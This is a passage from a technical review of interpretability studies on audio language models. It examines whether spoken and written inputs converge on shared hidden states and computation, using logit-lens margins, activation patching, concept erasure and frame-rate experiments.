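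The model labels each recording under three conditions: from the audio, from the transcript alone, and from the transcript with a written note of how the speaker sounded. The transcript alone gives a baseline, and the note shows what the model can do when it knows the answer. The score is the part of this range that the audio recovers:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{recall}_{\text{audio}}-\text{recall}_{\text{transcript}}}{\text{recall}_{\text{transcript+note}}-\text{recall}_{\text{transcript}}}.$$

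| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement (IViE) | 36% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| Four emotions (CREMA-D) | 48% | 23% | 92% | in training data |
| Four emotions (VESUS) | 24% | 16% | 43% | 59% |

In eight of these eleven combinations, the logit lens separates the classes well at the answer position in the late layers, correctly ranking a pair of recordings from two different classes at least 81% of the time. Peng and Nuchged count seven of the eight as cases where the model represents tone but underuses it. They exclude Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D because it nearly matches its reference there. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's states separate questions from statements perfectly, but the model answers "statement" every time unless the text gives the answer away.

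"Ignored" is too strong for some of these cases. On VESUS, the lens works best for DeSTA2.5-Audio at layer 32, the last layer, where it gives the model's output scores. The emotion shifts those scores in the right direction, but often not by enough to change which label scores highest. A bias towards certain labels would produce this pattern. Peng and Nuchged also point out that a model that gives more weight to explicit text than to tone would fall short of their reference.

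They then added to the answer state the average difference between two classes, such as angry and neutral. This shifted the output as expected in all 18 combinations they tried. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D recordings labelled angry rose from 37% to 100%. When the added difference was scaled up enough, however, the models also began to mislabel recordings from the other class. So the experiment shows that this difference controls the answer, but not that adding it helps a model tell the two classes apart.

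### Do audio language models merely transcribe?

An audio language model's speech states can carry loudness, speaking style and gender through to the last layer. Billa calls current audio language models "cascades in disguise", meaning systems in which a speech recogniser passes only its transcript to a separate text model. That is wrong as a description of what the speech states contain. Whether the answers depend on anything except the words varies by model.

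Qwen2-Audio comes close to Billa's description. Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe the speaker's tone in their own words. Qwen2-Audio identified only 1% of whispered recordings, and for 31% of the sentences its descriptions fell into the same category across all seven speaking styles. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94% of the whispers, and its descriptions stayed in one category for under 1% of the sentences. Yet probes identified style slightly better from Qwen2-Audio's last layer (79%) than from Qwen2.5-Omni's (74%). The amount of acoustic information in the states therefore does not predict how much of it the model uses.

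Overall, Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions were right 54% of the time and Qwen2-Audio's 20%. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training to produce speech as well as text, but the two models also differ in their training data and text model, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Both models' descriptions were much less accurate than the probes, partly because of vocabulary. The probes learned seven fixed labels, while the researchers sorted the free descriptions by keywords, with no category for "enunciated" speech.

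To test whether the models use acoustic information, Billa erased the directions that predict pitch and energy at all nine layers. Ultravox's accuracy at recognising emotion fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%, while Qwen2-Audio's fell from 43.5% to 25.5%. Billa takes the larger drop as a sign that Qwen2-Audio partly uses the acoustic information. But erasing 159 random directions instead lowered its accuracy even more, to 19.1%, so the drop may only show that performance on this task is easily disrupted. In Ultravox, erasing pitch and energy did more damage to sentiment classification, which depends on the words, than to emotion recognition. Billa suspects that the synthetic voices in the sentiment test are responsible.

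A simpler test is to ask for the speaker's emotion when the words give no clue to it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, gave five audio language models neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in emotional voices. Accuracy ranged from 16.5% for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 to 34.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Qwen2.5-Omni at 34.0%. Random guessing with each model's usual mix of answers would score 11% to 13%. The models' scores are poor, but a system that received only the transcript could not have reached 34%. Adding the written transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy to 19.8%, so the model can use tone when it receives only audio but largely stops doing so when it is also given the transcript.

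## Interventions that test whether the model uses the shared states

A question about tone tests whether a model uses information found only in the recording. Testing whether it uses the words in the same way for speech and text is harder, because both inputs contain them and a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Researchers have therefore tracked how the answer forms across layers, or changed hidden states and measured the effect on the output. If the middle layers convert speech into states that later layers can process as text, spoken and written versions of the same input should lead to the same answers, and making speech states more like text states should improve the answers or at least not make them worse.

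### Answer margins in the late layers

Hsu and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. They compared only the possible answers to each question. On BBH there are two, such as "yes" and "no". If $q^{(\ell)}$ is the probability that the lens gives an answer at layer $\ell$, with the two probabilities adding up to 1, the answer margin is

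$$m^{(\ell)}=q^{(\ell)}_{\text{correct}}-q^{(\ell)}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A margin of 0.4 means that the correct answer gets 70% and the wrong one 30%.

For each question, they subtracted the speech margin from the text margin and averaged the result over layers 23 to 28, the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. The average was +0.135 for the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only from text, and −0.230 for the 107 it answered correctly only from speech, a difference of 0.365 (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.443). So speech and text lead to different preferences in the late layers, after the high CKA in layers 10 to 21.

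The differences are modest, since a margin difference of 0.135 corresponds to less than seven percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The second group's figure is larger because of the scale. In logits (the scores before the softmax), the two averages are almost equal in size, at +0.90 and −0.89.

Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the model answered correctly, so the two groups' margins were almost certain to separate somewhat near the output. This was not guaranteed, because they grouped the questions using full written answers but measured the margins with a separate prompt that ends with "The answer is". The result cannot explain why the model went wrong, and Hsu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

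The logit lens result also does not show that speech and text first diverge at layer 23, because the lens may miss the answer in earlier layers. By layer 10, a linear probe identifies which of 34 subjects a SpeechMMLU question belongs to about equally well from speech (71%) and text (70%). But a probe can detect that a question is about anatomy even if the model's state lacks the information needed to answer it.

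The next table gives the average late margins, in logits, for questions that each model answered correctly only from text. The margins come from a smaller test with 300 questions per benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Text margin | Speech margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 0.63 | −1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BBH | 1.58 | −0.46 |
| MiniCPM-o, SpeechMMLU | 4.65 | 1.56 |
| MiniCPM-o, BBH | 1.92 | 0.45 |
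| LLaMA-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 3.04 | −1.50 |
| LLaMA-Omni, BBH | 1.02 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2-Audio, BBH | −0.44 | −1.11 |

The text margin is always larger than the speech margin, but the sign of a margin does not always match the model's answer. In MiniCPM-o, the speech margin is positive on questions it got wrong from speech, partly because the scoring program could not read many of its answers. On SpeechMMLU, Qwen2-Audio has a negative speech margin (−1.50) even on questions it answered correctly from speech but not from text. The margin is therefore only a rough guide to the answer in some of these models.

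### Sharpening attention to speech

Attention also spreads over more positions when a question is spoken than when it is written, especially in the late layers. In layers 23 to 28 of Qwen2.5-Omni, 90% of the last position's attention covers a median of 3.74 times as many positions for spoken questions, compared with 2.20 times in layers 7 to 21. The greater length of speech alone could explain this, since the model receives about 7.5 speech positions for every text token. The spread of attention over the speech positions did not clearly differ between correct and incorrect answers, with average entropies of 0.732 and 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1.

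To find out whether attention affects the answer, Hsu and colleagues changed it while keeping the recording, the number of positions and the weights the same. Let $p_j$ be the share of a head's attention to speech that falls on speech position $j$. They replaced it with

$$p'_j=\frac{p_j^{1/0.6}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/0.6}}.$$

The intervention makes large attention shares larger and small ones smaller. For example, shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. It applies to every head in layers 23 to 28, at the last position only, and keeps each head's total attention to speech unchanged.

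The model had to answer with the letter X or Y, each standing for one of two answers. Some models are biased toward one letter regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers also ran the test with the letters swapped and gave the two instructions in both orders. They measured the change in $|z_X-z_Y|$, the absolute difference between the two letters' logits.

| Edit | Original letters | Letters swapped |
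|---|---|---|
| Sharper attention to speech, layers 23–28 | +0.029, +0.033 | +0.008, +0.013 |
| Sharper attention to speech, layers 12–17 | −0.004, +0.001 | +0.006, −0.003 |
| Same late shares, shuffled among positions | −0.031, −0.034 | 0.000, +0.005 |
| More even attention to text, layers 23–28 | −0.018, −0.020 | −0.005, −0.030 |

Each cell gives results for both instruction orders. Sharpening attention in the late layers increased the distance in all four conditions, with every confidence interval above zero. Spreading attention more evenly over written questions reduced it in all four. Late attention therefore affects how strongly Qwen2.5-Omni prefers one letter over the other.

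A larger distance does not mean that the answers improved, because the distance has no sign and also grows when the model becomes more confident in the wrong letter. Before running the test, Hsu and colleagues decided to interpret the distance as a change in answer quality only if the model chose the option with the same meaning in at least 75% of cases after the letters were swapped. Agreement was 73.7% and 59.9% for speech, and 84.9% and 69.7% for text, so three of the four comparisons fell below the threshold.

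The effects are also tiny. The largest, 0.033, would change a probability by less than one percentage point. The log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.0038, which raises its probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Even without the problem of the letters, the edit could explain very little of the 12.6-point accuracy gap.

Another edit from the same study tests more directly whether speech and text share a computation. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones. Hsu and colleagues took the query from the written version of a question, applied it to the keys of the spoken version, and mixed the resulting attention into the speech run with a weight of 25%. If keys computed from speech worked like those computed from text, this attention should fall on the right moments in the recording and bring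 the output closer to the text run's.

The edit reduced the divergence between the two outputs by only 0.00003 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a query from the wrong question had about the same effect. This is weak evidence against interchangeable states, because the edit was mild and covered only the late layers. The same test in layers 10 to 21, where CKA is high, would be more informative.

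### Moving speech states towards text states

If the distance between speech and text states causes errors, removing it should prevent some of them. The simplest way is to give speech states the same mean and standard deviation as text states. For each coordinate, that amounts to

$$x'=\mu_{\text{text}}+\sigma_{\text{text}}\,\frac{x-\mu_{\text{speech}}}{\sigma_{\text{speech}}}.$$

When Hsu and colleagues did this to the input of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3% to 46.8%, no better than guessing between two answers. When they did it at the last layer, accuracy fell only to 61.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

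The failure at the input shows that the overall difference between speech and text vectors is not just an error to correct. Qwen2.5-Omni's first layers learned to process speech vectors with their original mean and spread, and the edit gives them vectors unlike those they were trained on. But these two layers are the least informative for testing convergence, because one comes before all of the language model's processing of speech and the other comes after it. Hsu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and report no result for the middle layers.

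Xiang and colleagues instead changed individual speech states, using the text state that each one matched. For a speech state $x$ and its text state $y$, they tried two edits:

$$x_{\text{angle}}=\|x\|\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},\qquad x_{\text{length}}=\|y\|\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The first edit, which they call angle projection, points the speech state in the same direction as the text state but keeps the speech state's length. The second keeps the speech state's direction and gives it the text state's length. They applied each edit either to the three speech states least similar to their text tokens or to every matched speech state. They tested the edits on short factual questions from VoiceBench.

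| Model | Text | Speech | Angle, worst three | Angle, all | Length, worst three | Length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 43.58 | 33.45 | 38.52 | 38.70 | 37.25 | 32.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 47.92 | 38.88 | 40.51 | 38.88 | 38.16 | 31.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 41.05 | 36.53 | 32.91 | 34.00 | 31.65 | 30.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.16 | 45.75 | 49.19 | 47.74 | 42.86 | 39.96 |
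| Qwen2-Audio | 58.77 | 35.08 | 35.99 | 34.18 | 33.27 | 34.72 |

Turning the worst three states raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points in four of the five models, but lowered it by 3.6 points in the fully fine-tuned Llama model. Xiang and colleagues report gains of 7.52% and 4.19% for the two LoRA models, which are relative to the starting accuracy and equal 3.4 and 1.6 points. Copying the length lowered accuracy in nine of ten cases, and after this edit one model answered a question about the biggest wasp by describing the Great Barrier Reef.

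All the scores are consistent with a test of 553 questions, which would give each a sampling error of about two points, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 5.1-point gain in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model and for the overall harm from copying lengths.

The larger problem is that angle projection gives the model information about what the speaker said. In one example, a model mistakes the spoken word "Brittany" for "Britain" and names English as the local language. It answers correctly after the edit turns the three worst-aligned speech states towards the text states for the written question. Better alignment may have helped the model use the speech, or the edit may simply have supplied the correct word. Turning the same states towards the text states of a different word would help separate these explanations. If the edit works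 by supplying words, the model's answer should match the substituted word.

Xiang and colleagues also describe the edited vectors as embeddings and don't name a layer, so the result provides little evidence about the middle layers specifically.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, repeated both edits on Qwen2.5-Omni, changing only the state at the last position of the prompt. On 201 questions about facts the model had recently learned from text, giving this state the direction of its written counterpart raised accuracy from 22.4% to 49.3%, while copying the length left accuracy unchanged. On 256 recorded questions with a written passage, copying the direction lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 22.3%.

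Again, the answer state comes from the written question and already contains much of what the model computed from text. The contrast between the edits is still useful, because the normalisation before each layer preserves a change in direction but removes most of a change in length. The growing Euclidean distance between speech and text states is therefore a poor guide to what the later layers can use.

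### Erasing text and decoding it

Billa took the opposite approach and removed text-like information from speech states. Concept erasure finds the directions in which hidden states vary with a chosen label and deletes them, so that no linear probe can recover the label. The method, LEACE, changes the state as little as possible. It has the form

$$h'=h-P(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $P$ picks out the part of the state that predicts the label. If the model needs that information, its answers should get worse.

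Besides the eraser for pitch and energy, Billa fitted separate erasers for the first word of each utterance, the character at each speech position and the frequency of each letter. Billa applied each one at all nine layers at once so that the model could not recover the information from a nearby untouched layer. The random control removes 159 directions to match the first-word eraser. The table gives accuracy in percent on news topics (four options), sentiment (two) and commonsense questions (five).

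| Erased | Ultravox: topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Sentiment | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| First word (159 directions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters (49) | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Letter frequencies (48) | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| Pitch and energy (2) | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
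| Random (159) | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary, but the scores of zero are too low to support this. A model that lost every word of the recording but still replied "positive" or "negative" would get about half of the sentiment questions right. Since the model scored 0.0% on 1,000 questions, it almost certainly stopped producing usable answers.

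Billa applied the erasers on every pass through the model, including those that generate the answer. Each word of the answer therefore loses the same directions as the speech, so the model may fail because it can no longer generate text. Billa left out the average $\mu$, which came from speech positions and made the model collapse when applied to generated text. Without $\mu$, the edit is $h'=h-Ph$, which also deletes the constant part of the states along the erased directions, whether or not that part has anything to do with words.

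The random control is inconclusive because 159 random directions in a space of about 4,096 dimensions hold only about 4% of a typical state, while fitted directions may hold much more. The pitch and energy row shows how much this difference matters. In Ultravox, erasing those two directions did more damage on all three tasks than erasing 159 random ones, although none of the tasks depends on pitch. A fair control would remove as much of the state as the text eraser does.

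The character eraser gives more interpretable results in Ultravox, where accuracy fell to 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense, both still above chance. The model evidently kept answering but lost some of the information it needed. The erasure could have done this damage while the model processed the speech or while it wrote the answer. Erasing only at speech positions and then comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers would distinguish these two cases. Another useful test would apply the erasers fitted on speech to written questions. If they did the same damage there, the model would have to store spoken and written words in some of the same directions, as convergence predicts.

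Billa also used Cohen's kappa to measure how much Ultravox agrees with the copy of Llama that receives the words decoded from layer 31. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For comparison, another copy receives a transcript from Whisper.

| Task | Agreement using words from layer 31 | Agreement using Whisper's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.943 | 0.933 |
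| Sentiment | 0.141 | 0.737 |
| Commonsense | 0.253 | 0.800 |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 0.556 |

Billa's test changes nothing inside Ultravox, so finding that the copy behaves like Ultravox does not establish Billa's claim that the decoded text causes Ultravox's answers. Both systems could recognise a topic from the same few keywords even if the words at layer 31 had no effect, and those words appear too late in the network for Ultravox to make much use of them. Low agreement on sentiment is just as ambiguous, because the logit lens misses some of the information in the states.

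### Tracing facts and sounds through the network

Editing many hidden states at once can break a model, so causal tracing, a form of activation patching, changes as little as possible. Researchers first damage the input so that the model no longer gives its original answer, then restore one hidden state from the undamaged run. If the probability of the original answer recovers, that state carried information needed to produce it.

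Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, used it to study factual recall in Spirit LM. They started from a set of almost 1,000 prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", made synthetic recordings of them, and kept those that the model completed correctly. They then added noise to the subject, here "Italy", and restored the output of one component at one position. The indirect effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

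$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{damaged}}.$$

With written prompts, Spirit LM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2, the text model it came from. The effect was strong at the subject, especially in the feed-forward steps of the early and middle layers, and again at the last position in the upper layers. Earlier research found the same pattern in text models, which appear to look up a fact while processing its subject and pass it to the last position later. With spoken prompts, the effect was much weaker and more spread out, although traces remained around the subject.

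Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms for recalling facts carry over only partly from text to speech. Spirit LM is a good model for this test because its speech and text states grow more similar from layer 2 to layer 20, a range that includes the layers where text models appear to look up facts. The partial transfer suggests that similar states need not trigger the same lookup.

But the method would weaken the effect for speech even if the mechanism were identical, because a word takes about seven speech tokens in Spirit LM and Modica and colleagues restored the positions one at a time. They used forced alignment to find the speech tokens for each text token, then combined those tokens' effects. Restoring one speech token of "Italy" cannot be expected to do as much as restoring the whole word. Restoring all of a word's positions together would remove this disadvantage.

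The indirect effect also depends on the answer's initial probability. Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.60 from text and 0.20 from speech, and noise lowers these to 0.10 and 0.05. If restoring one state recovers 60% of the loss in both cases, the indirect effect is 0.30 for text but only 0.09 for speech. Modica and colleagues acknowledge that noise, or the mapping between speech and text tokens, might explain part of their result. They also suspect the growing distance between speech and text states that Xiang and colleagues reported, but the edits to length provide little evidence for that explanation.

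Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, avoid the second problem by dividing the gain by the total loss:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

The researchers studied the four properties of sound from *AudioLens* (animal, emotion, gender and language) rather than words. The model hears a recording, reads a question with a list of options, and completes a phrase with its answer. In the damaged run, silence replaces the recording. The researchers then restore the states at a given layer, but only at the text positions, so recovery shows how much information from the sound has reached those positions by that layer.

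In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, recovery rises gradually and levels off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stays near zero through the early layers and rises sharply between about layers 18 and 31. In Voxtral, recovery peaks earlier than in the other models on emotion and gender.

Chen and colleagues infer that the Qwen models process sound and text independently for most of their depth, and suggest that developers could save computation by treating the early layers as text-only. That does not follow, because the speech states also pass through those layers and the experiment never restores or removes them. The early layers may be transforming speech into the form that the text positions later use, as convergence would require.

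In every model, restoring the state at a single position had the greatest effect when that position was the last one. This is partly automatic, because at the final layer the output depends only on that position. In the middle layers, restoring the state at the listed options (such as "male, female") also recovered part of the answer for some properties. This smaller effect is more informative, because it shows that the model had already collected relevant information from the recording while processing the options.

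Peng and Nuchged found a similar late effect for tone of voice. Copying the state at the answer position at layer 26 in Qwen2.5-Omni or layer 25 in Phi-4-Multimodal changed the model's label, but copying it at layer 1 had almost no effect. Patching in Qwen3-Omni also showed that the information leaves the audio positions before the late layers.

The depth of this transfer affects how to interpret similarity. In Qwen2-Audio, CKA between speech and text is highest at the last layer, which is too late to help the model answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity is high in the middle layers, where it could be useful. However, these tracing studies used properties of the sound, and the words might reach the text positions at a different depth.

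### What similarity implies about shared computation

Testing a model on facts it learned only from text is stricter than testing it on questions it could already answer. In their study of text updates, Hsu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,267 written questions and answers. It then answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when they were typed, but only 15.2% when they were spoken.

The speech states still contained information about which question was asked. For 600 questions, the researchers subtracted the average speech state from each speech state and the average text state from each text state, then found the text state closest to each speech state. It belonged to the same question 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. So the model could represent a spoken question much like its written version and still fail to give the answer it had just learned.

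Part of the failure may come from the prompt format rather than the speech. The typed questions had the same plain format as the training data, while the spoken ones had the model's usual audio format. Putting the typed questions in the audio format would show how much the format matters.

One attempt to repair the gap adds the same learned vector to the state at the last prompt position for every spoken question. This raised accuracy from 15.0% to 29.9% on 2,847 test questions. Another method, which also uses one shared vector, raised accuracy from 21.9% to 60.2% in a separate model that had learned 1,000 facts. A vector that is the same for every question cannot contain the answers. The states must already have held enough information to find many of them, which suggests that the remaining difference lies in an offset that kept the later layers from using that information.

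CKA and the search for the closest text state both subtract averages, so neither can detect such an offset. Both can show good alignment even when the model cannot use the states until the offset is corrected. The learned vector might also correct for the unfamiliar prompt format, in which case the offset would come from the task rather than from speech.

Some directions seem to work for both text and speech. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed how a cue to reason step by step changes the state at the end of a written maths problem. They averaged this change over 100 problems and added the resulting vector to the last few layers while four audio language models answered spoken questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for a vector computed from spoken problems. The cue is text in both cases, and the vector acts while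 the model writes its answer, so the result is stronger evidence of shared processing of the answer than of shared processing of speech. The paper reports no test with a random vector of the same size.

Models' errors are better evidence of a shared computation. Billa compared Ultravox with a system in which Whisper transcribes the recording and the same Llama model answers from the transcript. When both were wrong about a news topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of these cases the transcription was correct, so the mistake arose after the words were recognised. Some of this agreement may come from ambiguous stories, since any competent model might classify a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business rather than technology. But on commonsense questions, agreement with Ultravox rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the comparison system used Ultravox's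 own text model instead of a different one. Ultravox therefore seems to answer from speech in much the same way as its text model answers from a transcript.

This happens even though the logit lens finds almost no words in the first half of Ultravox. Speech can therefore lead to the same reasoning as text without becoming readable in the middle layers, at least with the logit lens. Qwen2.5-Omni has high CKA in the middle layers but still shows disagreement on a third of BBH questions. Both results are possible because a layer responds only to certain directions in a state, and the overall similarity of two states doesn't determine whether they match in those directions.

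Cosine similarity gives a stronger guarantee than CKA that the model processes two states alike, but only when the similarity is very high. If two states are identical, the same layer must process them identically. At a cosine of 0.9, two vectors of length 1 are still $\sqrt{2-2\times0.9}\approx0.45$ apart, which is easily enough for the model to give different answers. Similarity in the middle layers therefore makes shared computation possible but does not show that it occurs.

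A direct test would replace speech states with text states. In a recording of "The capital of France is", researchers could replace the speech states for "France" with the text state for "Spain" at layers 10 to 21 of Qwen2.5-Omni. If the later layers use both kinds of state in the same way, the answer should change from "Paris" to "Madrid", and inserting the text state for "France" instead should leave the answer as "Paris". Among the published edits, angle projection comes closest to this test, but it does not insert the state for a different word, so it cannot show that the model interprets the inserted state as a word.

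## Experiments that change the length and rate of the speech sequence

Qwen2.5-Omni receives about 7.5 speech positions for every text token of the same question. Redundancy is one explanation for both the accuracy gap and the poor resemblance between speech and text states. Each speech position may hold only a weak and repetitive part of a word, so the later layers would have to combine many speech states to get the information that one text state provides.

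If this is right, repeating the words of a written question should lower accuracy, and shortening speech without losing words should raise it. Accuracy should be highest when speech takes up about as many positions as text. Shortening speech should also bring its states closer to text states in the middle layers, or bring them close at an earlier layer. Most of the experiments measure only accuracy, so they do not test this last prediction.

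Extra positions do not dilute attention by themselves. Suppose an attention head gives word $w$ the score $s_w$, and the input contains every word $k$ times instead of once. All copies of the word together then receive the share

$$\frac{k\,e^{s_w}}{\sum_v k\,e^{s_v}}=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}},$$

which is the same as before. Redundancy must therefore do its harm in another way. The evidence for a word may be split among its positions rather than copied, or a model trained on text may cope badly with longer distances between words.

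### Repeating words and speech sounds

Hsu and colleagues repeated each word of written questions and measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Benchmark | Each word once | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMMLU | 73.9% | 67.4% | 57.3% | 51.2% |
| BBH | 62.4% | 56.2% | 55.4% | 53.5% |

Accuracy falls on both benchmarks, as the hypothesis predicts. But eightfold repetition lowers accuracy on SpeechMMLU by 22.7 points, while spoken questions, which are almost as long, lower the same model's accuracy by only about three. Most of the drop probably comes from how unusual the repeated text is. Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on a lot of speech and presumably on very little text like "the the capital capital". Some BBH questions also ask about the order of adjectives, which repetition obscures.

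Lengthening text by interpolation does less harm. Ye and colleagues stretched or compressed the embedding sequences of written questions by interpolating between neighbouring vectors, then gave them to Qwen3-4B, a text model. Its accuracy on MMLU, the text benchmark behind SpeechMMLU, stayed above 50% at 0.8 to 2.2 times the original length but dropped sharply below 0.8, so this model handles some stretching better than compression.

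In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied sequence length by training separate 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on different forms of about 50,000 hours of audiobooks. One model received each phone (a single speech sound) once. Another received each phone repeated for as long as the speaker held it, at 50 positions per second. Three tests measured whether a model preferred a real word to an invented one, a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and a sensible story ending to a poor one, so guessing gives 50%.

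| Input | Positions per second | Words | Grammar | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% |
| Phones, once each | 10 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% |
| Phones, repeated | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| HuBERT speech units | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Repeating phones lowers scores by about eight points on grammar and stories but has no effect on words. Replacing the repeated phones with real speech units keeps the length the same but lowers scores by another nine points on grammar and by 35 on words. Unlike phones, which are the same every time, the units for a word vary with the speaker and the delivery. In these models, that variation lowers scores more than the added length does.

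Even the eight points may overstate the effect of length. Each phone takes five positions on average, so about four in five predictions during training repeat the current phone, and the model learns little about language from them. The tests also compare the probabilities of whole sequences, and when phones are repeated, those probabilities depend partly on how long each sound lasts, which has nothing to do with grammar.

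Wang and colleagues also applied the output matrix to every layer, as the logit lens does, and repeated the word test at each one. The models trained on text tokens, or on phones merged into larger pieces, recognised real words in the earliest layers. The models trained on single phones did so in deeper layers, and those trained on repeated phones in deeper layers still, although all of these models scored about 85% by the final layer. This is the most direct evidence that a longer sequence delays the recognition of words to deeper layers. The experiment can't show whether speech states resemble text states, because each model received only one kind of input.

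### Eight frame rates with a frozen text model

In June 2026, Ye and colleagues published the broadest comparison of frame rates. They froze Qwen3-4B and a Whisper encoder and trained only the added modules, which have about 100 million parameters in total. These modules shorten the encoder's output, convert it to discrete tokens, map the tokens to the language model's input, and predict speech tokens for the spoken answer.

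Lowering the rate normally discards information. With 4,096 possible units per position, speech recognition deteriorated sharply below 12.5 positions per second. Ye and colleagues therefore let each position carry more bits as the rate fell, keeping every version at 600 bits per second.

| Positions per second | Positions per text token | Bits per position | Among the best for |
|---|---|---|---|
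| 50 | 15.1 | 12 | |
| 25 | 7.5 | 24 | |
| 12.5 | 3.8 | 48 | recognition |
| 6.25 | 1.9 | 96 | recognition, question answering |
| 4.17 | 1.3 | 144 | recognition, question answering |
| 3.13 | 0.9 | 192 | |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 240 | |
| 2.08 | 0.6 | 288 | |

On spoken questions from three benchmarks, accuracy first rose and then fell as the rate decreased, with peaks at 4.17 and 6.25. Ye and colleagues plot the accuracy at each rate and report that it differed by up to a factor of four between rates, but they list a score only for 4.17. At that rate, with the help of an extra training loss, the model correctly answered 30.7% of Llama Questions, a set of short factual questions.

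The model also had to answer in speech tokens at the same rate, so at 50 positions per second, both the question and the answer were about 15 times as long as they would be in text. The experiment therefore cannot separate the difficulty of understanding a long question from that of producing a long answer, which makes it weaker support for the redundancy hypothesis than it appears.

The frame rate mattered much less for speech recognition, which tests only the input. Word error rates ranged from 2.39% to 3.90% on clean recordings and from 5.97% to 8.16% on harder ones, with the best results at intermediate rates. Transcribing a question is easier than reasoning about it, so redundancy may not affect the two tasks equally. The training included spoken questions with written answers, and accuracy on those at each rate would show how much the frame rate affects reasoning about spoken input.

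Speech generation from text became steadily less accurate as the rate fell, and accuracy dropped sharply near the text rate of 3.32 tokens per second. Ye and colleagues attribute the advantage of 4.17 over 3.13 to variation between recordings. When someone speaks quickly, a rate near the average gives fewer speech positions than text tokens, and the stretching test suggests that this is harmful. They say that 6.25 also keeps almost all recordings within the tolerated range. But at that rate, speech is more than 2.2 times as long as text whenever the transcript has fewer than 2.84 tokens per second, which is not far below the average.

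Because the language model stayed frozen, it never learned to process long speech sequences. Qwen2.5-Omni did, so its best rate could be higher.

### Where an alignment loss helps most

At 4.17 positions per second, Ye and colleagues added a loss that pulls speech and text together at one chosen layer. They average the speech states of a recording and the text states of its transcript, scale both averages to length 1, and call the results $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

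$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\hat{x}_i\cdot\hat{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\hat{x}_i\cdot\hat{y}_j/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.07.$$

The loss falls when a recording is more similar to its own transcript than to the other transcripts in the batch, so it uses the relative test of convergence as a training objective. Because the language model is frozen, training can change only the modules around it.

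| Layer with the alignment loss | Llama Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | |
| Input embedding | 21.7% | −1.6 |
| One quarter of the way through | 25.0% | +1.7 |
| Halfway | 30.7% | +7.4 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 27.7% | +4.4 |

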